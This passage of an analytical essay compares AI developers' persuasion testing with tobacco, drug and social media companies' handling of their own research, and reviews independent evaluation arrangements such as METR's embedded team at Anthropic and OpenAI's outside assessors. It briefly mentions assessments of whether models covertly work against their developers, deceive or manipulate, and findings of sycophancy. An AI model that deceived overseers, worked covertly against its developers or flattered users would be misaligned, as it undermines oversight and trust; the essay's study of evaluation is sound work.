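Research on side effects is the part of medicine closest to an AI developer's safety test, because in both cases the company hopes to find little. The evidence on bias is weakest there. Cochrane found only four papers that compared how sponsored and independent studies reported harms. It estimated that sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.37 times as often, but the range was 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with no bias or with a great deal. Turner and colleagues say that journal articles on the older antidepressants often reported serious side effects incompletely. Heres and colleagues found reports that left out likely side effects,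 such as weight gain with olanzapine. These findings suggest that companies also understate unwelcome effects, but the well-measured bias in medicine is towards making products look effective, which bears more directly on what an AI developer might tell advertisers than on what it might tell regulators.

Drug trials also have agreed endpoints. Psychiatrists rate depression on a few standard scales, so Oostrom could compare hundreds of results from different sponsors. Persuasion researchers have not agreed on topics, outcomes or follow-up times. Registration is weaker without such conventions, because a company can choose a convenient measure before the study instead of after it. Oostrom makes this point about economics, which has fewer standard outcomes and where registers have arguably done less good. Persuasion experiments are closer to economics than to drug trials in this respect.

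Outsiders can repeat a persuasion experiment on a released model far more easily than a $35 million drug trial, so withholding a result may do less lasting harm in AI than in medicine. But the one-year deadline for posting drug trial results would be too late for models that developers replace within months.

Drug regulators require both tests before release and monitoring after it, so medicine also offers no support for choosing one over the other. The FDA often approves a drug on condition that its maker carries out further studies. Companies completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that required them, and published most of the results, according to RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026).

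The most important difference is that no regulator is known to hold a full set of AI developers' persuasion tests. Companies may send some results to the EU under its Code of Practice, but outsiders have no records to check the system cards against, whereas Turner and colleagues could check journal articles against the FDA's reviews. Nobody outside the companies can currently tell whether AI developers withhold worrying persuasion results almost never or as often as drug companies once withheld unfavorable results for antidepressants.

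A regulator's file helps only if outsiders can read it. For the eight oldest antidepressants, Turner's team relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests. Their files also covered only drugs that the FDA had approved. The agency has since begun to publish its letters rejecting other drugs, although a lawyer quoted in RAPS's *Expert: FDA's real-time release of CRLs may violate law* (2026) argues that this breaks the agency's own regulations. An equivalent file for AI would have to include models that a developer tested but never released, since those are the most likely to have produced an alarming result.

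## What tobacco and social media companies did with their own research

Researchers could catch omissions in drug companies' articles because the companies had to show their trials to the FDA. Cigarette makers had no such obligation for most of the twentieth century. Outsiders learned what the cigarette companies knew mainly from whistleblowers and lawsuits, which made millions of internal documents public in the 1990s. AI developers' persuasion research is closer to the tobacco case in this respect, because outsiders see mostly what the developers choose to show them. But the tobacco companies did far more than leave out bad results, and in 2006 a US federal court found that they had run a fraud for about fifty years.

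### A research programme from a public relations firm

By late 1953, studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer had alarmed smokers. In mid-December, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and asked the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton for help, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. They also agreed that no company would advertise its cigarettes as less risky than a rival's.

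The firm's head, John Hill, had given up smoking for his health a decade earlier. According to the historian Allan Brandt, in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, Hill thought advertising could not restore confidence because everyone knows advertisers are self-interested, whereas people trust science because it seems disinterested. So he proposed that the industry become a major sponsor of medical research. His staff also began looking for scientists who already doubted the link between smoking and cancer.

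On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies published the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers*, a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. The companies told smokers that there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer, and promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". The new committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, would distribute the money with advice from scientists who had no stake in the industry.

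The committee's scientific director, Clarence Cook Little (1960), wrote in *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory* that it had given independent scientists about $3.5 million in research grants over six years. According to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares technology companies with tobacco companies, the council claimed by 1986 to have provided more than $130 million in funding, resulting in nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of the science was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They preferred research that might link lung cancer to something else, such as keeping birds as pets.

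Even excellent research on the basic biology of cancer helped the tobacco companies, because it kept scientists busy with other questions and made the sponsors look responsible. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the council had supported. An AI developer could benefit in the same way by generously funding research on foreign propaganda while funding none on how its own chatbot influences customers.

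A company's choice of research topics is weak evidence of bad faith by itself. Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues (2024), in *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, found that papers with tobacco industry involvement or funding were mainly about subjects such as chemistry and toxicology, and much less often about health, but any manufacturer might study the chemistry of its product. The case against the tobacco companies is strong because their own documents record why they chose their topics.

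### What the companies knew

The US government sued the companies in 1999 under a law against racketeering, and the nine-month trial produced almost 14,000 exhibits. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a brief that quotes the judge's findings, the companies had already documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke when they published the Frank Statement. Over the following decades, they accepted internally that smoking causes disease while telling the public that the question was open. A senior Philip Morris executive later said that this gave smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking". An industry memo from 1969 stated that "doubt is our product", as quoted in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007).

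Tobacco companies also studied how nicotine acts on the body and used what they learned to design cigarettes that would keep people addicted. In public, they denied that nicotine was addictive.

The tobacco companies' research on "low tar" cigarettes resembles a persuasion test more closely, because it concerned the gap between a measurement and real use. By the early 1970s, the companies knew that smokers made up for the reduced nicotine by taking more puffs, inhaling more deeply or covering the ventilation holes with their fingers. Smokers therefore took in more tar than advertised, but the companies kept marketing these brands to people worried about their health. A persuasion score from a single short chat could be similarly misleading if the developer knew from its own records that customers returned to the chatbot every day and that the effects added up.

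Lawyers controlled much of the tobacco research. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes how the legal department at Brown & Williamson screened scientific reports from related companies so that it could claim legal privilege over them. In 1986, the company's lawyer advised its parent group to "cease producing information" abroad that would help people suing it. Fear of lawsuits can also discourage AI developers from testing, though the tobacco case is extreme.

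At the trial, the companies argued that their promises in the Frank Statement had been sincere and that decades of grants had fulfilled them. On appeal, they did not challenge the judge's findings of fact. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), upheld most of the judgment, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*. The trial judge had, however, found no proof that the companies deliberately held back designs for less hazardous cigarettes.

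### Reviews of passive smoking

From the 1970s, tobacco companies also faced evidence that secondhand smoke harms nonsmokers. They set up the Center for Indoor Air Research to fund studies of secondhand smoke while hiding the industry's involvement. Bero reports that notes from a 1988 meeting of the British tobacco industry describe a plan by Philip Morris to organise teams of scientists around the world "to keep the controversy alive".

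In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) measured how strongly scientists' ties to the tobacco industry were associated with their conclusions. Of 106 reviews of existing research published from 1980 to 1995, 39 (37%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful.

| Authors | Reviews | Concluded "not harmful" |
|---|---|---|
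| With tobacco industry ties | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| Without known ties | 75 | 10 (13%) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion in the two groups:

odds ratio = (29 ÷ 2) ÷ (10 ÷ 65) ≈ 94

After adjustment for article quality, topic, year and peer review, the odds ratio was 88, with a margin of error from 16 to 477. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with industry ties were "88 times more likely" to find no harm, but this confuses odds with probability. Based on the raw percentages, they were about seven times as likely. By comparison, company-sponsored drug studies were only about 1.3 times as likely as others to reach a favourable conclusion.

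The gap is probably larger in part because someone writing a review has more freedom than someone running a trial. Review writers decide which studies to include and how much weight to give each, and Barnes and Bero found that this was done systematically in very few of the reviews. An AI developer writing a system card has similar freedom when it turns several imperfect tests into a verdict on whether the model is below a threshold. The tobacco reviews suggest that readers should trust such a verdict less than the numbers behind it.

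The study doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind. Hill's staff had searched for sceptics from the beginning, so many of the authors may have doubted the evidence before they met anyone from the industry. But a company that hires only sceptics can still get the conclusions it wants from honest people, and so can a developer that chooses outside evaluators who tend to find AI persuasion weak. Readers could have allowed for the authors' ties if they had known about them, but three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding.

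Industry criticism of other people's research was sometimes correct. According to Bero, the US Environmental Protection Agency improved its assessment of passive smoking in response to valid objections. But the objections also helped the companies gain time. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe a Philip Morris strategy called "sand in the gears" that delayed the assessment by two and a half years.

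### Meta's studies of its own users

Social media is a closer comparison than cigarettes because, like a chatbot, it influences what people see, think and feel. Social media companies also hold detailed records of use that outsiders can't examine.

In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook (now Meta) employee, gave internal documents to American regulators and the press. According to one widely reported slide, 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they felt bad about their bodies. The company replied that for 11 of the 12 problems covered, more of the girls struggling with them said Instagram had helped than said it had hurt. Both statements describe how girls believed Instagram affected them, which may differ from its actual effects.

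The documents also show why a company's own research can be valuable. Harvard's Shorenstein Center found 70 distinct recommendations in the studies that accompanied Haugen's report to regulators. One set of documents covered Project Daisy, which made "like" counts less visible to relieve stress among teenagers. Haugen would have had much less to disclose if Facebook's staff had never looked for harm, so companies may do less research if the public punishes them for what their researchers find.

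Meta planned an experiment that could answer the question those surveys left open. The experiment, Project Mercury, began in 2019 and was meant to explore effects on polarisation, news habits and well-being, according to Morris in *Allegations against Meta*. In 2020, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. Those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. American school districts suing Meta allege that it then called off further work and declared the findings tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company, as Carrier Management (2025) reported from unredacted court filings.

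Some Meta staff disagreed with that decision. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta accused of burying internal study linking Facebook deactivation*, one wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", and another compared Meta to tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were bad and kept that to themselves. The school districts also allege that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls (Reuters' *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*).

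Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, gave a different account, quoted in Legal Reader. He said the study was a pilot to test whether the researchers could overcome expectation effects, and that Meta stopped it because they could not. Expectation effects are a real problem in such experiments. Participants know they have left Facebook, and if they have read that using it makes people unhappy, they may expect to feel better and report that they do. Standard persuasion experiments have less of this problem because participants can't easily tell whether they are in the control group.

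Both disputes therefore depend largely on whether the pilot was sound. If it wasn't, Meta had a reason to stop, and its alleged statement to Congress could have been accurate. If Meta wrote down, before seeing the results, what the pilot had to achieve for the study to continue, and the pilot fell short, Stone's account would be convincing. It would be much less convincing if nobody at Meta had called the method inadequate until people reported feeling better. Either way, Meta could have published the result with its objections, as Anthropic did with its inconclusive test.

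In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality and that its lawyers had intervened in the work. Meta rejected the account as a false narrative built from a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety and well-being, in its virtual reality division since 2022. Meta could have approved that many studies and still had lawyers stop or alter the ones most likely to embarrass it. The tobacco companies could also point to a long list of studies.

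The evidence against Meta is weaker than the evidence against the tobacco companies. The account of Project Mercury comes from the company's opponents in a lawsuit, who chose which internal messages to quote, while the tobacco findings came from a judge who had heard both sides for nine months. Meta has also let outsiders take part in some of its research, including a study of the 2020 US election conducted jointly with academics.

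### The Grey Hoodie comparison

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies' funding could keep academics from looking for bad results, which would leave the companies with less to hide. Their paper's title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a Philip Morris effort to recruit European scientists with no previous connection to tobacco. They compare the two industries on four aims: looking socially responsible, influencing universities, shaping research questions, and finding sympathetic academics. They have no documents like those that revealed the tobacco companies' motives, so they do not claim that technology companies pursue these aims deliberately.

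Their main evidence comes from the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 33 professors who had published on the ethics of AI and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had received grants or awards from large technology companies, a group that included Google, Facebook and OpenAI. Including past jobs, internships and funding as a student raised the number to 32.

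Those percentages leave out 16 ethics researchers whose funding was unclear. The share with direct funding would be 39% if none of the 16 had received a grant or award, and 71% if all of them had. The four universities are also among the richest and best connected, so professors elsewhere may have fewer ties.

A more serious weakness is that the count shows only who received money. Barnes and Bero compared the conclusions of authors with and without industry ties, but Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether funded professors were more favorable to technology companies than unfunded ones. They cite internal documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" on some subjects. This is better evidence of influence, but it concerns the company's own employees and the academics who work directly with them. Their broad definition would also include one of the authors, a former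 Google intern.

Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that their analogy is "polarizing and imperfect". Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and it is easier to show that smoking killed someone than that an algorithm damaged a democracy. They say they chose tobacco partly because readers' gut reaction against it made them think more critically about conflicts of interest. Relying on a gut reaction is odd in a paper about undue influence, although disclosing it lets readers allow for it. Google has used similar reasoning about funding to question a campaign group's critical research, because the group received money from Oracle, a rival.

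To run the missing test for AI persuasion, researchers could collect the published experiments, hide the authors' names and funding, ask independent readers how dangerous each paper makes AI persuasion look, and then compare the answers by funder. They would need to analyse advertising and safety research separately, because developers' incentives differ between the two.

### How far AI developers resemble tobacco companies

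The Frank Statement told smokers that cigarettes were safe, whereas AI developers have often publicised dangers that nobody had yet demonstrated. OpenAI's first safety framework described a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest, and Anthropic published the Claude scores that fell in the range of its upper threshold. The nearest equivalent among the tobacco companies was Liggett, which eventually admitted that smoking causes cancer and helped the government's case. Partly for that reason, the court imposed no restrictions on it.

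But a developer could issue many warnings about what future models might do and still say nothing about how its current chatbot affects lonely customers. The tobacco fraud rested on false statements about cigarettes that people were already smoking, so warnings about future models are a poor test of whether a developer is candid about its current products. Such warnings can also help sales, because they make a company's models sound powerful.

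Competition makes it harder for companies to stay silent together. The cigarette companies agreed not to advertise one brand as safer than another, whereas Anthropic has run advertisements criticising OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. A developer also gains little by hiding an ordinary persuasion score for long, since outsiders can test the released model. It could gain more by hiding evidence in its own records about customers who have used a chatbot for months. Project Mercury is a closer precedent for that risk than most of the tobacco history.

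The comparison with tobacco would become much stronger if internal documents showed conduct like this:

| What tobacco companies did | Equivalent in persuasion testing | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Denied in public what they accepted in private | Calling a model no more persuasive than people after an internal test found the opposite | A test report dated before the public statement |
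| Ended research that threatened them | Cancelling a study of dependence on a chatbot because early results looked bad | The original plan, and messages about why the study ended |
| Let lawyers choose projects and screen reports | Letting lawyers decide which persuasion results to publish | Drafts, and the lawyers' changes to them |
| Hid payments to scientists | Secretly paying academics who call AI persuasion harmless | Contracts and payment records |
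| Used research on addiction to sell more cigarettes | Using research on dependence to make a chatbot harder to leave, while denying it | Records of product and training decisions |

The system cards and experiments described above contain no evidence of this kind. They have gaps, but these could have explanations other than concealment. The lack of public evidence does not clear the developers either, because internal documents can take decades to become public. The largest release of tobacco documents came in 1998, 44 years after the Frank Statement, and Anthropic published its first persuasion study in 2024.

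## Ways to organise independent evaluation

Most of what the public knows about tobacco companies' research came out through lawsuits, decades late. An evaluator working inside an AI company could see its research records while they still matter, and an outsider can test a released model without access to those records.

An independent evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests the developer's models. Being outside does little to guarantee independence, which also depends on who chooses and pays the evaluator, what access it gets, and who can redact or delay its findings. It also matters whether the evaluator tests for persuasion at all, and what happens after a bad result.

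### Governments and universities

Outsiders without special access have produced most of the best evidence on how well AI persuades people. The UK AI Security Institute took part in the experiments in which AI beat canvassers and debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues ran these experiments on commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so they did not need a developer's permission to choose the design or publish the result. The drawback is that the public was already using the models when they were tested.

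The institute also tests some models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. It can publish its findings and warn ministers, but it can't stop a release, and developers can withdraw from the agreements.

University researchers work in much the same way with less money. They also face legal risk, because developers' terms of use often forbid political campaigning or manipulation, and a persuasion experiment can look like either. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. The EU's Code of Practice includes a similar promise for qualified outside evaluators who follow basic rules.

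Legal protection for persuasion research would need a clear limit, because experiments can wrong the people being studied. The Zurich researchers tested GPT-4o on users of Reddit's ChangeMyView forum who had not agreed to take part, and Reddit threatened legal action. A sensible rule would protect experiments on people who have consented, even if they don't know whether they are talking to a machine.

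### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. Six METR employees have workspace and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can redact information in categories fixed in advance and decides whether a passage belongs in one of them.

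Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is fair when it comes to access, but bank examiners have more power because they work for a government agency that can punish the bank. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

METR's published assessments of Anthropic have covered misaligned models and the automation of research, not persuasion. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which was also about misalignment.

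OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four outside assessors:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
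- **Transluce** will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation.

Only Transluce's work comes close to persuasion, and it concerns propensity, not efficacy.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week assessment by Transluce, starting in early December. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI pays for computing. OpenAI must approve the staff and can refuse requests for more access, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact non-public information.

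Transluce's terms do not allow it to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI held back a model because it was too persuasive, Transluce could not tell the public what it had found. It could tell the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full report and, according to OpenAI, can delay a release.

Several safety researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had narrow assignments and no access to employees' conversations on Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026),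 Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible assessors, but he also concluded that it had not kept the promise.

### Rivals, auditors and regulators

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from testing each other's models with some safeguards switched off. A rival has skilled staff and a strong incentive to find faults. It will also think of different tests, which VentureBeat reported was one of Anthropic's reasons for the exercise. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it examined except OpenAI's o3, but neither company measured whether the models changed people's minds.

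Rivals that regularly test each other's models might also learn to be lenient, each expecting the same in return. Both would lose if regulators decided that persuasive models needed licences. The cigarette companies' agreement not to attack one another's products on health grounds shows that competitors can cooperate when their whole industry is under threat.

When OpenAI described the outside testing of GPT-5, it listed deception, cyberattacks, laboratory work and models' ability to act alone, but not persuasion.

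Auditors could eventually evaluate persuasion independently, but current rules don't require them to. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law shares California's definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes most harm from persuasion, so auditors would probably have little reason to examine persuasion unless a developer had made promises about it.

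The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is a set of voluntary pledges. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Those commitments concern safety teams and internal controls in general, so a company could meet them without testing persuasion.

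The EU Code is the most promising of these rules for persuasion because signatories must assess harmful manipulation for every model it covers. They must also use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified after a proper search. The developer chooses the evaluator, but the AI Act also allows the European Commission to test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue for breaking the rules.

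The first table compares who controls each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can redact or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Taxpayers | The institute, for tests of released models |
| Academics | The academics themselves | Universities and grants | Nobody, but a company can close their accounts |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Mainly METR's donors | Anthropic, within set categories |
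| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Varies, and Transluce takes no fee | OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other | The two companies | Each company, for its own tests | Each company, for its own report |
| Illinois audits | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | Unclear until audits begin |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | Unclear |
| EU Code | The developer, though the Commission can appoint experts | Usually the developer | The developer, in the public version |

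The second table compares what the evaluators can see and do.

| Arrangement | Access | Persuasion tested? | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Public models, and some unreleased ones | Yes, in large experiments | Publication and advice to ministers |
| Academics | Public models | Yes, often | Publication |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information | No published test | Publication, then Anthropic decides |
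| OpenAI's four assessors | Selected models, records and staff | Only a review of manipulation tests | Publication, then OpenAI decides |
| OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other | Models with some safeguards off | Sycophancy only | The tested company decides |
| Illinois audits | Unclear | Not yet, and probably not later | Unclear until audits begin |
| White House accord | Unclear | Not yet | No legal penalty |
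| EU Code | Enough to do the evaluation | Required, but results may stay private | The Commission can demand changes or impose a fine |

The evaluators with the best access have not tested how well models persuade, and most evaluators who have tested it lacked access to unreleased models. One exception is the outside review of Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns for Claude Mythos Preview, but those simulations involved running propaganda operations rather than persuading real people.

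### Redactions and dismissals

A developer's redactions can remove important evidence from an independent report. In November 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

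Commercial confidentiality is a serious reason to redact evidence that reveals how a company trains its models, but a poor reason to redact a persuasion score, because a rival would learn almost nothing useful from it.

METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether it mattered, so readers at least knew that evidence was missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI. Without such a right, readers could mistake a heavily redacted report for a complete one.

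A developer may also influence a report without redacting it. Anthropic could have vetoed an earlier review of its August risk report, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions. But reviewers who know that a company can block publication may soften their wording from the start, which no redaction notice would reveal. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Such a delay makes sense when assessors find a security flaw, but much less sense when they measure how persuasive a model is.

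Evaluators also rely on employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how communication with METR was handled, and said that talking to METR was the job.

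The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company can properly fire people who leak secrets, but it could also use a secrecy rule to punish people who tell an evaluator something awkward. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because other employees can't see the evidence either.

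The rules that OpenAI agreed with Apollo Research a month later are clearer but give the company more control. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently, as Mowshowitz notes. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. Employees now know what the rules allow, but anyone reporting a cancelled persuasion study would have to expect the company to find out.

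### Whether independence changes findings

Outside reviewers have found faults in Anthropic's risk reports without overturning their conclusions. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the argument relied on a small staff survey, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, supported it, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

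In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. One of the indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but it sounded more certain than the private one. Only someone who had read both could notice the difference, just as researchers needed the FDA's files to see what was missing from articles about antidepressants.

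These cases don't prove that an evaluator's independence makes the difference, because METR's staff may just be careful readers. A field experiment in India provides much better evidence. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits in Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could lose a customer.

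Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, they made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, and set it high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, about one in five.
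- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, low enough for a factory to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The largest cuts came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate reports.

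The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might do little if the factory still paid for the audit, and payment from a central pool might do little if nobody checked the work. The regulator could also order a factory to close, whereas most AI evaluators report to nobody with that power.

Pollution is also easier to check than persuasion. An engineer who remeasures a chimney with the same instrument should get a similar reading, whereas two honest teams can get very different persuasion scores by choosing different topics or human baselines. Rechecking would catch false reports of persuasion only if everyone first agreed on how to run the test.

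Credit ratings suggest that who pays an evaluator matters even when it has a reputation to protect. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. They once charged the investors who used the ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the gap between the two dates as a natural experiment. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. After Standard & Poor's started charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was among bonds that would bring in larger fees or were of lower quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest.

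The rating agencies' later record was much worse. According to the official US inquiry into the financial crisis, 83% of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Bad models and a housing crash contributed, so payment can't explain all of the downgrades. In 2010, Congress told the financial regulator to study a system in which an independent body would assign agencies to securities. The regulator never adopted such a system, and the agencies and their customers had little reason to want one.

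Meta's study of the 2020 US election shows how much a company can influence research even when it doesn't pay the outside researchers. Academics designed experiments with Meta's staff, registered their plans in advance and had final control over the content of their papers. In one experiment, volunteers saw Facebook or Instagram posts in chronological order instead of the order set by Meta's algorithm. After three months, the researchers detected no significant effect on political polarisation.

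Meta agreed to let Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observe the project as an independent rapporteur. In *Independence by permission* (2023), Wagner judged the research rigorous but said that the collaboration should not be a model for future ones. Meta's employees controlled the raw data and knew much better than the academics what the company could measure, so they greatly influenced the choice of research questions.

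In a later comment in *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, during the experiment. The experiment had therefore compared the newest-first feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm. The study's academics replied that their results described the algorithm as it was at the time, and that they had warned against assuming the same result under other conditions. Both points are fair, but readers who thought the study described Facebook's usual algorithm would have been misled. An AI developer could cause the same problem by updating a model halfway through a persuasion test, even for a good reason.

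### The outsiders' own interests

Evaluators who work inside a company depend on it for access, which can affect their judgment even if nobody threatens them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. That standard may be too strict for a field with so few experts, but if it is relaxed, readers should treat METR as a well-informed reviewer rather than an auditor.

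Evaluators can also have a financial interest in the developer. According to a news report cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a sign of independence, but any evaluator that could one day sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Apollo Research had published joint work with OpenAI before the pilot. That work gives it useful experience, but it also means Apollo is partly reviewing methods it helped to test.

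Staff also move between AI developers and evaluation groups, in both directions. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Former developer employees know where to look for problems, so banning them from evaluation work would lose valuable expertise. OpenAI's protocol deals with the resulting conflicts of interest through disclosure and cooling-off periods, which are most useful when they also cover people who hope to get a job but have not yet accepted one.

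Governments that evaluate models can have conflicts of interest too. Britain wants AI companies to invest there and signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, while its AI Security Institute was testing their models. A government may also want to use persuasive AI itself. In 2024, Reuters reported that the US military had run a secret online campaign in the Philippines to discredit a Chinese Covid vaccine. An intelligence agency might use a study of which instructions make models most persuasive to run its own campaigns. These conflicts are a reason to have university researchers and evaluators from several countries run the tests.

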